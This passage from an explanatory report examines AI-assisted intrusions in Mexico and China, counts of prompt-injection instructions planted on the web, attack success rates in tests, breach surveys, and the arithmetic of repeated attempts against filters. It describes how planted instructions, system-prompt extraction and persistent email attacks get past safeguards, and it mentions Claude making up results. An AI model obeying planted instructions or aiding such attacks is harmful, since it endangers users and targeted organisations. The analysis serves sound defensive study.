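This is why account monitoring matters, and the Chinese case is the best evidence for it. The Mexican case is less encouraging because Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating what Gambit had told it, and there is no public sign that its own monitoring had detected the activity earlier. The bans may also have come too late to interrupt the intrusions. Dragos writes that Gambit recovered the material in late February, while Check Point Research says the intrusions ended in the middle of that month. Anthropic, however, says that it disrupted the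 activity.

Monitoring has other limits. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so when the Mexican attacker also used GPT models, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see the whole operation. No provider monitors an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware. Stolen access keys also make monitoring harder. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys.

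Banned attackers can also return under another name, and others can copy them. Unit 42 compares the Mexican case with a campaign reported in June 2026, in which the attackers also used several language models to solve problems as they arose. Trend Micro found a separate group using similar methods against financial organisations in Brazil from April, but could not tell which model the group was using.

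In all these cases, the victims' own defences had to fail as well. Gambit found evidence that the Mexican attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Trend Micro saw some attacks fail because the victims' systems were well configured and the AI agent could not get further into the network. Banning an account prevents its use against anyone, but an organisation that repairs a flaw is protected from every attacker who would have exploited it, with or without AI.

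### How much did the models add?

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's November 2025 report. CyberScoop reports that British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised its lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise an attack on their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

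The complaint about evidence was fair, because nearly everything known about the Chinese campaign comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own service. The company says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but that does not let anyone else check its conclusions. The complaint applies much less to the Mexican case, where several firms have examined material that came from the attacker.

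Critics also point to the companies' commercial interests. A report that Claude can do the work of a team of hackers advertises Claude's abilities, and Anthropic argues that defenders need those same abilities. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Trend Micro and Dragos sell protection against attacks like these.

Still, some of what these companies reported does not help them sell their products. Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had made up results. Dragos, which could profit from fear of attacks on water supplies, writes that AI gave the attacker no new capability against industrial systems and that public discussion has exaggerated the danger. The companies' commercial interests are more reason to doubt descriptions such as "unprecedented" than to doubt the logs.

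The hardest objection to answer is that skilled attackers could have done the same without AI. Beaumont described the techniques in the Chinese campaign as off-the-shelf, and Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools. Researchers interviewed at the time also doubted that AI agents could carry out multi-step tasks without human help, but Anthropic has since described groups of agents working against several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

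Even when attackers use familiar techniques, AI makes a difference, mostly by reducing the labour involved. A technique can do far more damage when one person can use it against dozens of organisations at once. Dragos estimates that Claude cut the time needed to develop attack tools from days or weeks to hours. According to Claims Journal, Amazon's researchers found that a small group with widely available AI tools had broken into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries. Working alone, the French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

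None of this evidence measures what the same attackers would have achieved without a model. Anthropic defines "uplift" as the additional harm that AI makes possible, but its case studies have no comparison group, and investigators can only estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. A model's autonomy is a poor measure of uplift because, according to Anthropic, people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report.

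How a model helps probably depends on who is attacking. A state intelligence service already has skilled staff, so a model mainly lets it work faster and against more targets. Someone with less skill may gain abilities as well as time. The clearest example is the attack on the Monterrey utility, where Claude identified the importance of a system that the attacker seems to have known nothing about. But the attempt to get past the password and into the control systems failed.

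## How common these chains are

Individual cases such as EchoLeak and the break-ins in Mexico show what attacks on AI systems, or attacks made with their help, can do, but not how often they happen. Nobody seems to have counted complete chains, from an input that a filter missed to the harm it caused a person or company. The available figures cover parts of the chain. Some are counts of attempts, such as instructions planted on web pages, and others are counts of vulnerable models, researchers' demonstrations or incidents with real victims.

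### Instructions planted on the public web

In 2026 Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match seemed out of place, and then had people check the results. Most initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases.

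Many of the genuine instructions were harmless too. Some were pranks to change an assistant's tone, and others were meant to add useful context to a summary. Some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number of the instructions were designed to steal data, and a few to delete files on a user's computer. Google considered these attempts crude and saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

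The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that Google gave no estimate of how common planted instructions are. Without a starting number, the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the Common Crawl archive for October 2025, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). The table groups the instructions by apparent aim, and some have more than one.

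| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were meant to steal data, and nine of those were only meant to make the model reveal its system prompt. Website operators had planted 78% of the total, often to protect their content from automated copying. Many of the instructions classed as disruptive may have the same purpose, since site owners who dislike AI scrapers have a reason to feed them junk. Most of the instructions are therefore poor evidence of attacks on ordinary users.

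The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that the instruction was hidden from human readers. It was 0.6% for closed commercial models. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. None of these models had tools, so the test measured how often they followed the instructions but not what damage this could cause.

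Both scans relied on known phrases, so they would miss an instruction that reads like ordinary text. For example, the prompts Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons politely ask an assistant to remember a company and may contain none of these phrases. The scans would also miss pages behind a login and sites that show the instruction only to AI visitors. Most importantly, they did not cover email or private documents, so neither count would include attacks like EchoLeak and ReLeak, which both began with an email.

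The security company Forcepoint published a similar report. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought identical wording on several sites suggested organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions they found. But site owners copying anti-scraping text from each other would also produce this repetition.

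### How often attacks work in tests

Attacks succeed much more often in tests than in the web scans, partly because the attackers are more skilled and can try repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, collects developers' own figures for how often prompt injection succeeds within ten attempts against models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate has fallen over time but remains relatively high. An update published in November 2025 as part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put it at about half, and developers have since released stronger models.

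A public competition produced rates that look far lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and 0.5% of about 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust. These are rates per attempt, so comparing them with other rates requires knowing how many attempts each one allows. If attempts were independent, an 8.5% chance on each would give a 59% chance of at least one success in ten, and a 0.5% chance would give about 5%.

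Other studies count how many models or products researchers can defeat at least once. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 hosted models a secret code, told them to protect it, and had a human-directed AI agent try to talk them into revealing it. The agent succeeded at least once with 296 of them. The researchers had not finished testing 50 of the other 67 and had discarded 17, so those models did not necessarily resist. The catalogue also included niche models that few businesses would use, and Serpa and colleagues say their result is not an estimate for models in general. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, attacked nine production applications end to end, trying to steal data from eight and to control devices and calendars through the ninth. Attempts in one form almost always failed, while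 those in another succeeded 43% to 83% of the time.

All of these are demonstrations, so they show how well an attack works once somebody tries it, but not how many people try it outside a test. An attack with a high success rate can still have very few victims if criminals have easier ways to get what they want.

### Breach surveys and incident databases

Surveys of companies come closer to counting cases of exploitation. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations in its annual study had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

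IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* covers 602 organisations that knew they had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 21% therefore does not mean that attackers breached the AI systems of a fifth of all companies. It also includes attacks that have little to do with content filters, such as model inversion, in which an attacker infers private training data from a model's answers.

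IBM puts the average loss at $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall. The prompt injection average probably comes from a small group. If the 21% applies to all 602 organisations, that is about 126, and prompt injection accounts for only some of those, so a few very expensive cases could raise the average considerably.

eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* adds that 92% of organisations with AI-related incidents lacked adequate access controls for AI. But if most organisations without such incidents lack these controls as well, the 92% says little about the cause.

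IBM also says in its announcement that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". This separate figure covers breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, even if the system they attacked contained none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that sources on attackers' use of AI rarely allow confident attribution. Alarming figures help IBM sell its security products, so the survey is better evidence that companies report such incidents than of how common or costly they are.

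*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that public databases of AI incidents had indexed more than a thousand failures by mid-2025. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Cline release is number 1680, which suggests that the total has kept growing. But these entries cover failures of every kind, including many that involved no attack. They also cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems ran without an incident over the same period.

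### What repeated attempts do to the odds

A filter that stops most attacks can still fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose a company's email assistant has a filter that stops 90% of hostile emails, and the model follows the instructions in half of those that get through. Each hostile email then has a 5% chance of success (0.10 × 0.50). If an attacker sends 20 emails and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

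With a filter that stops 99% of attacks, each email has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds falls from 64% to about 9.5% (1 − 0.995^20). The attacker can get back to 64% by sending about 205 emails, which costs almost nothing. Willison has argued that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, because an attacker needs only one to work. This is too harsh if most attackers give up after a few tries, but it is fair for a company targeted by a patient attacker.

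If the application has no way to send data out, no data leaves with either filter, however many emails arrive.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that the attempts are independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same result every time, so 20 copies of one email will all pass or all fail. With the 90% filter, they have a 10% chance of passing. If they pass, and the model's response varies from one copy to the next, the model will almost certainly follow the instructions in at least one. The attack's overall chance of success is then about 10%, not 64%.

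Differences in skill also lower the figure. If half of all attackers never succeed and the other half succeed with 10% of their emails, the average success rate is still 5% per email, but a randomly chosen attacker has about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 emails.

A US government test found a similar effect. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes five attacks on an agent that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% when testers tried each attack once to 80% when they tried it 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly have worked, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked easily.

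An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed. When CAISI and its British counterpart designed new attacks specifically for that model, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes a simulation in which an attacker adapted over as many as 25 attempts. The attacker eventually got past every combination of guardrails built from prompts and detectors, although the simulation assumed that guardrails weaken with each attempt. Defenders can learn too, for instance by blocking a sender after the first few suspicious emails.

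The 64% figure is therefore too high for someone who keeps resending the same email, and may be too low for someone who improves each version without being noticed.

### Why the record may undercount or overcount

Data theft is easy to miss because the owner still has the data, and attacks like those on Copilot leave few visible signs. A company that discovers a theft may settle privately with the customers affected. The number of hacked Instagram accounts became public through required notices to state authorities about personal data, but a company that loses source code or a negotiating plan may not have to report the loss.

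Even a known data theft may be missing from a count of filter bypasses. If the application's logs contain the conversation but not the filter's result, an investigator cannot tell whether the filter approved the hostile text, was switched off or never received it. The investigator might then record the theft as an ordinary data breach.

Publicity can make these chains seem more common than they are. A security firm that finds a flaw has good reason to give it a memorable name and promote it, and the flaw may then appear in the firm's report, the vendor's advisory, dozens of news articles and an incident database. Someone who counts reports could mistake one demonstration for several attacks, or for actual harm, as in the OECD's entry on SearchLeak.

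The way incidents are labelled can also inflate the count. The cause of the Instagram takeovers is disputed, and counting them as prompt injection would add as many as 20,225 hacked accounts to a category that otherwise has few confirmed victims.
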